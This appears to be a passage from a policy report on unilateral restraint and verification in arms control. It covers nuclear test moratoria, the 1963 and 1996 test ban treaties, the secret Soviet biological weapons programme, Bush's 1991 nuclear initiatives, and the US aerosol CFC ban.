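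In public, the Soviet government blamed the West's "threatening attitude" in the dispute over Berlin for its decision to resume testing, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"*. In private, Khrushchev gave the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, more reasons, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He said that France had kept testing without protest from the world, that the inspections the United States wanted were really espionage, and that the Soviet Union had a moral right to catch up because it had held fewer tests than the Western powers.

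The Americans questioned Soviet motives from the first day. On August 30, the White House (1961) accused the Soviets of "complete hypocrisy" about disarmament, and the next day it called their announcement "atomic blackmail" (White House, 1961). Kennedy later said that the Soviets had been preparing in secret for many months while American and British diplomats negotiated in good faith.

American intelligence partly supported him. *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), a September 7 assessment published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, found that the Soviets had been preparing their test sites for many months. But it called those preparations "contingent" and judged that the decision to test probably came in late July. AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, also dates the decision to July, when Khrushchev announced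 it at a Kremlin meeting where only Sakharov openly objected.

Preparing to test in case the other side resumes is different from planning all along to cheat, but the two are hard to tell apart from abroad. The Soviets had some reason to prepare, since Eisenhower had declared the United States free to test and the American military was pressing Kennedy to resume. A panel of outside experts had also advised the administration to resume if the Geneva talks did not make timely progress, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

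The September assessment pointed to military needs, above all developing missile defences, combined with Western firmness over Berlin, as the reasons for the Soviet decision. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) similarly traced the announcement to Khrushchev's fear that he was losing the chance to win concessions over Berlin. Distrust of the United States was therefore probably not the main reason.

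Distrust was only part of the reason the Soviet Union objected to inspectors. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A government with that worry would keep inspectors out even if it believed they had come only to look for tests.

### Did the broken moratorium make a treaty harder?

After the breach, the United States was no longer willing to rely on a promise that nobody could check. In October 1961, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another uncontrolled moratorium. When India proposed an uninspected ban at the United Nations that autumn, the United States replied that a treaty was the way to end testing. In March 1962, Kennedy said that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that leading scientists in a free society would not stay ready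 for years to conduct tests that might never happen, while the Soviet Union could prepare in secret and resume whenever it liked.

This may have kept the two sides from reaching a wider agreement. In the spring of 1960, they had come close to a treaty banning all tests except small underground ones, which they would have suspended under a moratorium. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. Then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and a summit where the two sides might have finished the deal produced nothing. After the breach, a moratorium on small underground tests was no longer an option.

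The American position softened on other points. On September 3, 1961, two days after the Soviets resumed testing, President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Macmillan offered to end atmospheric testing immediately, but Khrushchev refused (*Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, 1961).

In the early 1960s, American officials usually spoke of 20 inspections a year. By the winter of 1962–63, they were asking for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. If the breach had made them generally less trusting, they would more likely have asked for more inspections. The Soviet figure was usually three, but it fell to none in late 1961 and returned to two or three at the end of 1962.

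By then the two sides were only a few inspections apart, and a misunderstanding helped keep them apart. After two informal conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, held without an interpreter, the Soviets believed he had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the lower figure, and Soviet diplomats kept citing it after Kennedy had corrected Khrushchev.

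The dispute over inspection had begun in 1958, so the breach cannot have caused it. The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which the signatories could monitor without sending inspectors onto each other's territory. This suited the United States, which had stopped accepting Soviet promises it could not check. But Eisenhower had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, before the breach.

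### Kennedy's speech and the treaty of 1963

On June 10, 1963, Kennedy gave a speech at American University about relations with the Soviet Union. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude toward the Soviets, which he called "as essential as theirs", according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not either. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

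Negotiations opened in Moscow on July 15. Khrushchev immediately ruled out all inspections, which left only the limited ban to discuss. The negotiators initialled the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty ten days later, their governments signed it on August 5, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment". He argued that the speech and the halt drew a Soviet response, much as GRIT would predict. The Belfer Center commentary lists several more exchanges, including cuts in bomb material production, defence budgets and the number of troops facing each other in Central Europe. It adds that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson.

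Kennedy's halt followed most of Osgood's advice. He announced it in advance as part of a broader policy, the Soviets could check it from a distance, and he could reverse it. But it required very little sacrifice, because the United States had finished its last atmospheric series on November 3, 1962, and Kennedy was promising not to start another. A president who only wanted a rest between two series could have promised the same thing. Khrushchev had made this point about Eisenhower's offer in 1958.

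It is also hard to credit the speech with the talks, because Kennedy announced in it that he, Khrushchev and Macmillan had already agreed to send negotiators to Moscow (*Big 3 OK A-Ban Talks In Moscow; U.S. Sets Moratorium on Tests*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 1963). The speech didn't supply the terms either, since the Soviets accepted, with two exceptions, a draft that the Americans and British had written in August 1962. The exceptions concerned peaceful explosions and the right to withdraw, and the negotiators traded one for the other on their third day.

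The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a strong rival explanation. It frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and each called for progress on arms control in their letters as it ended. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that public fear of fallout might never have produced a treaty without the shock of Cuba and Khrushchev's need to reduce the cost of the arms race. But the crisis does not explain the timing very well. The draft had already been proposed, and Khrushchev went on rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963. He had a reason to, since the ban would still allow underground tests and, according to a history from the Hoover Institution, Moscow thought the West was better at them.

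Public concern about fallout also cannot explain a change of mind in 1963, because it had been strong since the mid-1950s. It does help to explain why the two governments chose to ban the tests that spread fallout.

Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the timing better. China opposed the treaty and was building its own bomb. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate. Soviet and Chinese leaders were holding bitter talks in Moscow at about the same time.

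Burr and Montford give Kennedy some of the credit, concluding that secret messages between the three leaders and then the speech "broke the ice". The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Both sides had wanted some kind of agreement since the Cuban missile crisis, and a draft was available. The speech made it easier for Khrushchev to accept something he had refused for years, but the messages and the break with China came at nearly the same time, so nobody can tell how he would have acted without the speech.

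The thaw had slowed by autumn. Etzioni blamed excessive public hopes, objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching American election year. The treaty also did little to slow the arms race. The American military supported it on conditions that included continued testing, and the government began preparing larger underground tests the same month it signed. France and China refused to join and later held more than 70 atmospheric tests between them.

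### The moratorium that the United States did not match

In late July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reports that a private American group had first suggested a moratorium to the Reagan administration, and wrote to Moscow in January 1985 after the State Department turned it down.

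Gorbachev meant the halt to last until the end of the year but kept extending it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. In January 1986 he extended it to March 31, and then until the next American test. The United States held that test on April 10, and Moscow declared the moratorium over the next day. After the Chernobyl accident later that month, Gorbachev restored the moratorium until August 6, and in August he extended it to January 1, 1987.

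The United States tested again in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month after a 19-month pause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series*, a Soviet spokesman said the United States had conducted 26 tests during the pause, four of them unannounced.

Many American officials saw the moratorium as propaganda. In August 1986, analysts at FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign media, wrote that the latest extension seemed aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But they also noted that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify it to his own public and might face pressure to resume testing. This should have counted in his favour, because he would have been less likely to risk trouble at home for propaganda alone.

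The United States would probably have kept testing even if it had believed Gorbachev. The Reagan administration said that as long as the United States depended on nuclear weapons, it had to test them to keep them safe, reliable and effective. On that view, the United States was in a prisoner's dilemma, and would have lost something by stopping even if certain that the Soviets had stopped for good.

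The comparison with 1958 supports this reading. The Soviet Union made much the same move both times, and Eisenhower matched it after seven months. He had little faith in Soviet intentions, but he thought testing was isolating his country, and his advisers told him a ban would protect its lead. Reagan's government valued the tests themselves more highly.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The administration also objected that nobody could verify a complete ban. To address this, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 to put American-made seismic equipment at three places around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Americans staffed one station and Soviets the other two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The two groups planned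 similar stations around the American test site in Nevada.

Khrushchev had refused to admit more than a handful of inspectors a year, and eventually refused to admit any. Now foreign scientists were living in Kazakhstan and monitoring for explosions. The Soviets also let foreigners visit the test site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Break With Secrecy, Let Foreigners View Main Nuclear Test Site* reports that, during that visit, an official cited the joint project as proof that reliable detection was possible.

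Admitting the scientists was better evidence of a change in Soviet policy than extending the moratorium again, because it meant giving up some of the secrecy that Soviet leaders had protected since the 1950s. Another extension repeated an earlier gesture.

The project was a limited test of verification. It was private on the American side, so it did not commit the US government to anything. On the Soviet side, the Communist Party leadership approved it and ordered its propaganda department to promote it. The stations helped to confirm that the Soviets were observing their moratorium, but when the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing in February 1987, officials told the scientists to switch off their instruments for at least three days.

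The stations did not persuade the Reagan administration to join the moratorium either. In December 1986, months after the scientists had begun work, it was still refusing on the grounds that its weapons needed testing. Better verification could address a fear of cheating, but it did not give a government that wanted to keep testing a reason to stop.

### From 1987 to the treaty of 1996

In September 1987, the two governments agreed to begin full-scale talks on testing by December 1. They announced this the same week the Soviet Union held its 16th test since ending the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. Neither side had to stop testing for the talks to begin, so it is hard to credit the moratorium for them. Relations were also improving for other reasons, and that week the two sides agreed in principle to ban their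 intermediate-range missiles.

Domestic protests contributed to the next Soviet halt. By early 1991, a powerful movement in Kazakhstan was campaigning against the tests there, and the military had moved them to the Arctic, where people also protested. The Soviet Union stopped testing for four months, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Call Halt to Underground Tests for 4 Months*, while the United States again rejected a total ban. In October, Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and Russia continued the moratorium.

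This time other countries followed. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush's administration, and President Clinton later extended it. The Soviet offer had changed little since 1985, but the United States no longer needed new warheads to counter the Soviet Union. Congress could also act when the executive would not, which matters to a foreign government making a unilateral offer. Gorbachev's first moratorium may have helped American supporters of a ban make their case, but the end of the Cold War is enough to explain the French and American halts.

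The Soviet halt of 1985 failed to stop American testing. Its most useful result was the monitoring project, which the Soviets found easier to allow while they had no tests to hide from foreign instruments. They gave up 19 months of tests and caused some strain with their own military, but the United States did not use the time to pull decisively ahead.

France broke its moratorium in 1995 and held six tests in the South Pacific. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1961, it announced the series beforehand and said it would then sign a complete ban. People around the world protested, but the negotiations continued. China tested until July 1996. In September, France and China joined the United States, Russia and Britain in signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground.

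Burr and Montford note that by 2003 instruments could detect, with "high probability", explosions above one kiloton in any environment. Opponents in the United States still said nobody could verify the treaty, and Senate Republicans had blocked its ratification.

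## Disarmament without inspection: biological weapons in 1969 and short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

Arguments over inspections helped delay a nuclear test ban for years. A government can avoid such arguments by giving up a weapon unilaterally, without asking to inspect anyone else, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969 and short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. After 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme to make them. In 1991, it responded within eight days and later withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons, although nobody outside Russia knows how many it destroyed.

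### Nixon's renunciation

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He did not make this conditional on what other countries did. According to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the US government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

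The announcement left open whether the United States would keep toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Botulinum, for example, comes from bacteria but is itself a chemical. To keep making it, the Army would have needed much the same facilities as it used for biological weapons, so outsiders would have had good reason to doubt that anything had changed. On February 14, 1970, Nixon gave up toxins too, including any that chemists might learn to make without bacteria.

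The military case for keeping biological weapons was weak. Germs take days to work, the wind can blow them back on the side that releases them, and the United States could already threaten an attacker with nuclear weapons. But secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. On this view, Nixon renounced the weapons partly to persuade those countries that they were not worth having, a message Tucker calls misleading.

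Tucker thinks the Vietnam War was probably another influence. People at home and abroad were condemning the United States for spraying toxic herbicides such as Agent Orange, and Nixon could renounce biological weapons as a gesture to these critics while continuing the spraying.

Nixon was therefore giving up weapons he had little wish to use and wanted to keep out of other hands. Under the costly-signal model, this revealed little about his intentions towards the Soviet Union. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) also examines the decision's unintended consequences. The Soviet programme grew enormously in the following years, but it is doubtful that Nixon's decision was the reason.

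### A treaty without inspectors

The renunciation left Nixon free to support a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone. Governments had previously negotiated about biological and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed separating them until 1971. Soviet and American negotiators then agreed on a final text that dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The British representatives were apparently furious, according to Wellerstein's *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

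Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Nixon's decision made the treaty easier to reach, because the United States had no weapons programme left to protect. There is little sign that it also weakened the treaty by reducing American bargaining power, which is the effect of acting before negotiations in Hoel's pollution model. The Americans helped to take inspections out of the draft, and they probably expected little harm from Soviet cheating with a weapon they had just dismissed as useless.

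The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under civilian cover, and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Several factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Scientists used genetic engineering to produce bacteria that resisted several antibiotics at once. Carus (2014), a specialist at the US National Defense University, called this possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War.

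### Whether the Soviets believed Nixon

One explanation for the expansion is that Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating too. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, heard Leitenberg speak in 2012 about his and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the programme. According to Wellerstein's notes, the Soviets were completely convinced that the United States was breaking the convention, because they would have done so in its place. People who reason this way are very hard to reassure, because they decide what the other side is doing before looking at the evidence.

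The FBI and the US Army made matters worse by feeding the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research, starting in 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing to develop biological weapons. Other government agencies knew nothing about this. The CIA and the National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

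But nobody could credibly retract the false reports. As Wellerstein points out, the Soviets would hardly have believed an American statement that part of the intelligence they had received was invented. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the American deceivers had been "a little too clever". His title refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who spied for the United States and passed on some of the false reports.

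In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that they also suggested it may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax in particular.

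Two years later, Leitenberg was more sceptical, telling Congress he had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former officials of the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, and senior scientists and managers from the programme. His conclusion is compatible with the book, because the false reports could have influenced which germs the Soviets worked on without being the reason they had a programme.

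The timing doesn't settle the question. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971, when the double agent's messages were reaching Moscow. Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee papers available to researchers never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992. Officials hiding the programme in 1986 had no particular reason to discuss why their predecessors had expanded it.

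Better evidence would have to come from the people who made the decision, and there is almost none. Russia still keeps the documents from the time secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was meant for attack. Most of what historians know comes from scientists and managers in Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the programme. Zilinskas cautions that even these managers were not cleared to know how the leadership reached its decisions.

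Some of them seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, said he believed it until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found they had long been out of use. He defected the following year. Leitenberg warned that some of Alibek's claims are right and others are not. Even if Alibek did believe it, a manager's belief is poor evidence of what the Politburo thought twenty years earlier. A government that wants its scientists to break a treaty has an obvious reason to tell them that the enemy is already doing so.

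The Soviet Union also had motives that did not depend on the United States. Zilinskas thinks the way the military acquired weapons contributed, as did biologists who wanted to catch up with the West. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had led a campaign against genetics that crippled Soviet biology for a generation. By the early 1970s, Western laboratories were learning to alter genes, and Soviet biologists offered the armed forces new weapons to win support for their field. An American programme, real or imagined, would have helped them make their case.

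Many people in the Soviet programme probably thought Nixon's renunciation was a sham, but the evidence that this belief caused the programme's expansion is weak, and the evidence that American deception caused it is even weaker. The Soviet Union had built biological weapons for four decades without a false report to encourage it, and its spies never found a secret American programme in the two decades after 1971. If fear of such a programme had been the main motive, their failure to find one should have raised some doubts.

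Whatever its effect in Moscow, the deception shows how one part of a government can undermine another's concession. The CIA also did this by keeping a few grams of shellfish toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed. A Senate investigation made this public in 1975, the year the convention came into force. The disclosure came far too late to explain the Soviet decision, but anyone in Moscow who already doubted the Americans could now cite the Senate's findings.

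### What the discovery did to trust

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

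The discovery came while Gorbachev was negotiating deep cuts in other weapons. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed him or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that Soviet leaders debated how to manage the cover-up.

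Gorbachev had inherited this lie. He may have wanted to shut the programme down, but admitting to it would have meant confronting his generals when he was already losing control of the country. Wellerstein concludes that a government tempted to break a treaty should consider the position it will leave later, reforming leaders in.

His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites to visits. The negotiators spent three years on the details and gave up in 1996. Western aid achieved more. American and European governments paid to convert many of the civilian institutes to peaceful work. This got their experts inside, where they could see what the scientists were doing, but Russia never opened its three main military laboratories to outsiders.

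In 1998, officers who had run the Soviet programme began repeating old accusations about American biological weapons, according to *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre. One of them, General Valentin Yevstigneev, had headed the military directorate responsible for the programme. Leitenberg regards all the earlier Soviet accusations as fabrications, so their revival is poor evidence that Yevstigneev believed them. But it does show that under a treaty without inspections, each side can keep accusing the other indefinitely. Governments tried during the 1990s to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose legitimate secrets.

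### Bush's offer and the Soviet reply

Two months after the last of those fifteen protests, President George H. W. Bush gave up most of America's short-range nuclear weapons and asked Gorbachev to do the same. He did this without inspections, despite his earlier experience.

Bush announced on September 27, 1991 that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and all its warheads for ground-launched short-range missiles, roughly 2,150 weapons. It would also remove short-range (or tactical) nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, destroying many and storing the rest. It would take some long-range forces off alert, but keep nuclear bombs for its aircraft in Europe.

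Susan Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* calls these measures "unilateral-reciprocal", because the United States would act on its own while challenging the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Bush asked the Soviets to destroy their nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, as well as their nuclear land mines and nuclear warheads for air-defence missiles, two kinds of weapon the Americans no longer had. He also asked them to remove tactical nuclear weapons from their ships and submarines.

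Gorbachev replied on October 5, promising to destroy the artillery shells, the land mines and the warheads for short-range missiles. He would move the air-defence warheads to central stores, destroy some of them, and take tactical weapons off ships and submarines. In the same speech, he declared the one-year halt to nuclear testing that Russia later extended. He also suggested that both countries remove nuclear bombs from their front-line air units. The United States did not accept this, although NATO soon decided to halve the number of such bombs in Europe.

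The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. On January 28, 1992, Bush announced further cuts, mostly to programmes for new long-range weapons. The next day, Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's commitments on Russia's behalf. He said Russia would destroy a third of its tactical naval weapons, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its tactical bombs and missiles for aircraft.

NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that the exchange led the two sides to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, more than any treaty had achieved. Koch notes that the American stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest cut ever in so short a time. The initiatives were not the only cause of these reductions, because the end of the Cold War had left many of the weapons without a purpose.

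### Why speed mattered

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow held Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup. Afterwards one Soviet republic after another declared independence, and several had nuclear weapons on their territory. The short-range weapons were the most worrying because they were small, numerous and spread among ordinary military units. A new government could seize them, or someone could steal and sell them.

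A treaty would have taken too long. The two countries had spent nine years negotiating START, their agreement to cut long-range weapons. They signed it in July 1991, and it came into force in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Tactical weapons would also have been especially hard to inspect. To confirm that a government has dismantled a warhead, inspectors have to get close to secret designs, and the US Navy had a long-standing policy of never confirming whether a given ship carried nuclear weapons.

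Bush's officials put his first package together in about three weeks. By early May 1992, the last Soviet tactical weapons from outside Russia had arrived there, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete.

The lack of inspection interrupted the transfer of weapons from Ukraine, even though everyone was in a hurry. In March 1992, Ukraine stopped sending its weapons to Russia, complaining that it had no assurance that the Russians would destroy them. It resumed after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the work. The United States had gone without this sort of check, but Ukraine had more reason to ask for one, since any weapons that Russia kept would have strengthened a powerful neighbour.

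The United States also paid for some of the Russian effort. Late in 1991, Congress set aside up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The money bought equipment such as safer containers and railway wagons. The aid made the promises easier to keep and gave American officials some knowledge of the work's progress, though much less than a treaty would have.

In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early argue that Bush's personal willingness to accept risk is necessary to explain the initiatives. They rely on prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Bush faced a potentially terrible loss in the autumn of 1991. If they are right, another president facing the same Soviet collapse might have waited for a treaty.

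### The dispute over Russian compliance

The promises were political and had no legal force, and neither government said how many tactical weapons it started with. When Russia later reported destroying a certain share of its stock, outsiders could not check the share or the total.

By 2004, American officials were publicly questioning Russia's compliance. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not kept all its promises, especially on ground-based weapons. Russia's foreign ministry replied that it had carried out almost all of them, and that they had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. Because the two governments had no agreed text, neither statement could contradict one.

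The uncertainty affected later negotiations. When the US Senate approved the New START treaty on long-range weapons in 2010, it told the president to seek talks with Russia about the difference in tactical stockpiles. Those talks never took place. Outside estimates of Russia's remaining tactical arsenal have generally ranged from one to two thousand warheads, several times the American number. Russia objected to the American bombs in Europe, which Bush had deliberately left out of his offer.

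Relations had deteriorated much further by 2018, when *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) described the whole structure of American and Russian nuclear reductions as unravelling, with each government accusing the other of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty had a detailed inspection system for its first 13 years, and it collapsed anyway in 2019. It is therefore hard to blame the bad relations of those years on the lack of inspections in 1991, although it did make one particular quarrel impossible to resolve.

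### Why the Soviet Union answered so differently

Neither president gave up much that he wanted to keep. Nixon thought he could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones. Many of the weapons Bush withdrew from Europe were too short-ranged to reach Soviet territory and would have exploded in Germany or in countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. Both sacrifices were small, so their size does not explain why the Soviet Union responded differently to the two offers.

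Bush's request was far more specific than Nixon's. Bush named the weapons he wanted destroyed, so Gorbachev could answer point by point, and the public could see within days which points he had accepted. Nixon announced what the United States would do and left the rest to diplomats in Geneva. But a clearer request would probably not have helped him, because the Soviet Union signed the convention that came out of those talks and continued its biological weapons program even though the convention clearly banned it.

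The larger difference was in what the Soviet leaders wanted. In 1971, their generals and biologists were pressing for a bigger programme, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to be caught. In 1991, Moscow was as anxious as Washington to get nuclear weapons out of the breakaway republics, and had already begun to remove some from areas of unrest. Bush's offer let Gorbachev tell his armed forces that they were giving up weapons in exchange for American cuts rather than simply retreating.

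Trust in the other side's general honesty explains little of this. Bush made his offer despite good evidence that Gorbachev was lying about biological weapons. He needed to believe only that Gorbachev would act on short-range nuclear weapons, where their interests coincided, and that the United States would be no worse off if he did not. In terms of the game between developers A and B, each side had little to gain by exploiting the other and little to lose if its restraint went unmatched, so very little trust was enough.

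Going without inspectors did much more damage in the biological case. The treaty gave suspicious governments no right to inspect Soviet laboratories, so the Soviet Union could run dozens of them for nearly two decades. When the truth came out, it discredited even Gorbachev, who was trying to end the Cold War. In the nuclear case, the most urgent promise was to remove weapons from ships and from the non-Russian republics, and outsiders could learn something about that without inspectors. Ukraine, for example, knew when the weapons had left its territory. Destroying warheads in a closed Russian plant left no such evidence, and governments were still arguing about it decades later. Even an unverified exchange of stockpile figures in 1991 would have given them a starting point.

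## Environmental rules set by one government first: aerosol sprays and airline emissions

The governments that stopped nuclear tests or scrapped weapons gave up something of their own, but a government that makes an environmental rule before others do can also make foreigners pay. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy ozone, and its own manufacturers bore the cost. Nine years later, governments agreed on a treaty to cut CFCs worldwide. In 2012 the European Union began charging airlines from every country for the carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to and from Europe. It suspended most of the charge within a year, and the global scheme that followed requires much less of airlines.

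### The aerosol ban

In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding the ground from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science, but its customers acted sooner. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed.

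The federal ban came in March 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays by October 15 and stop producing the sprays by December 15, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). The government exempted some products it considered essential, such as certain inhaled medicines. The United States was the largest producer and consumer of CFCs, so its ban was enough to level off world emissions for a few years, as Militello (2019) notes in *The Battle of Montreal*. After that, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam outweighed the reduction from the ban.

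The ban left American producers with idle plants and little power to raise prices. Because of it, they lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays, and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, became the world's leading producer. This was much like the "free ride" that Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter had feared.

### How American industry changed sides

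DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that American rules gave American companies a reason to want international ones, because they did not want foreign competitors to escape the same costs. That describes 1986 well, but in the years just after the ban, competitive disadvantage did not make the industry ask for a treaty. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed controls on other uses in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against them. Over the next few years, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped looking for substitutes.

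The prospect of a second American rule did more. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. EPA officials soon said that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. A 1977 law let the EPA regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. A DuPont environmental manager and the Alliance's director both came to believe that strict domestic controls were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began, the Alliance, which represented about 500 companies, accepted international controls. The aerosol ban probably helped make the threat believable, because the government had already banned one use of CFCs based on a theory.

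DuPont also saw a chance to make money. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Hardly anyone would pay that price unless governments restricted CFCs. Dialogue Earth credits the substitutes more than the regulation, arguing that technical progress since the 1970s made each political step easier. DeSombre's evidence suggests that, at least in the 1980s, the prospect of regulation prompted the work on substitutes, since DuPont resumed its research only in 1986, when a treaty was already likely.

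### How Europeans read American motives

In late 1983 the United States joined Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland in the Toronto Group, which was seeking international limits on CFCs. The group pressed for cuts in aerosols, which the United States had already made. The EC instead proposed a ban on new production capacity, which the Toronto Group said would freeze market shares and favour countries with capacity to spare. Each side was proposing a rule that would mostly burden the other. In January 1985 American negotiators presented a new theory that the ozone layer might collapse once chlorine passed a threshold, but their European counterparts called it "alarmist". The convention concluded in Vienna that March set no limits on any chemical.

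Many Europeans suspected a commercial motive, remembering that the United States had cited damage to the ozone layer, among other reasons, when it restricted landings by Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. This account comes from a history of the talks by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, as summarised in a sharply partisan Marxist review by MC5 (2000), *Ozone Diplomacy*. After the Alliance and DuPont changed sides in 1986, European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them.

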